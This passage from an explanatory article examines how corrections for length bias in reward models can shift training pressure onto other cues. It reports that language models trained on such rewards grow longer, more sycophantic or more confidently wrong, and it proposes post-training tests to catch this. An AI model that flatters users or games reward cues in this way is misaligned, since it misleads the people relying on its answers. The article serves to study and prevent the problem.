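The published proof differs only in using positive correlations between length and the second cue, so that cue falls when the correction removes length. The researchers' definition counts any change in another cue, up or down, as redirection. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of substitution, but the table shows that the argument also works when the second cue rises.

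The theorem shows only that fixed tests can fail, and it depends on the test answers differing from those the language model writes. If a developer tests on the model's own answers and knows λ, they can estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer by e^(r/λ). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the model rarely wrote before. Fixed tests do carry some information in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and others in which ten reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of the language models trained with them by reinforcement learning.

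The researchers also found the problem in a published method that estimates the relationship between length and reward across all answers and subtracts it. The method reduced the average size of the correlation across all prompts together from 0.32 to 0.04. But a language model in training chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four newer reward models now gave lower scores to longer answers. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. When one of the corrected reward models picked the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A second method, which three of the researchers had helped develop, did better and improved answers to general prompts for four of the five reward models.

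### A test after training

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a correction by its effect on a language model's answers. The developer trains one language model with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, or uses each reward model to pick the best of many answers. The developer then compares the two sets of answers on quality and on several cues, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer should repeat the test with language models from at least two families, because the result depends on each model's tendencies. The judge of quality should be independent of the reward model, or it may share the same biases.

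A correction can shrink all the scores, which has the same effect on training as a larger λ, so the developer should report the spread of scores before and after the correction. If quality falls, the developer should also try weaker versions. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong, and if none does, the correction is removing something that raters had good reason to value.

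None of the 30 published methods that the researchers surveyed had passed such a test. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained model's answers, but their developers did not report what happened to other cues. For the remaining 13, nobody measured quality after training. Nobody measured whether any of the corrections made the trained model more confident, either. Despite these gaps, some of the methods may well have removed the bias cleanly.

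A newer method by Liu and colleagues comes closer to providing this evidence. It corrects for several cues at once, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Many reward models compute the final score as a weighted sum of internal measurements. The method finds the direction in those measurements that corresponds to each cue and reduces that direction's weight, as long as the reward model still predicts preferences almost as well as before. For each new dataset, it corrects for only the cues that most influence the scores.

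On Arena votes that went against style cues, average agreement rose from 33% to 51%. A test made up of such votes would also reward overcorrection, since a reward model that always chose the plainer answer would do very well. The results after training are more informative. An AI judge scored the answers for quality from 1 to 10 and also for sycophancy:

| Language model | Reward model | Words | Quality | Sycophancy |
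|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 274 | 4.24 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| | Corrected | 285 | 4.53 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 301 | 3.85 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.11 |
| | Corrected | 291 | 4.01 | 0.03 |

Training with the corrected reward model made answers shorter and less sycophantic, with the same or better quality. This result, from two families of language models, is good evidence that reducing length need not increase sycophancy. But Liu and colleagues did not measure stated confidence or factual accuracy after training, both of which got worse under the length penalty. The quality scores may not reveal such a problem, because an AI judge can also overlook a confident mistake.
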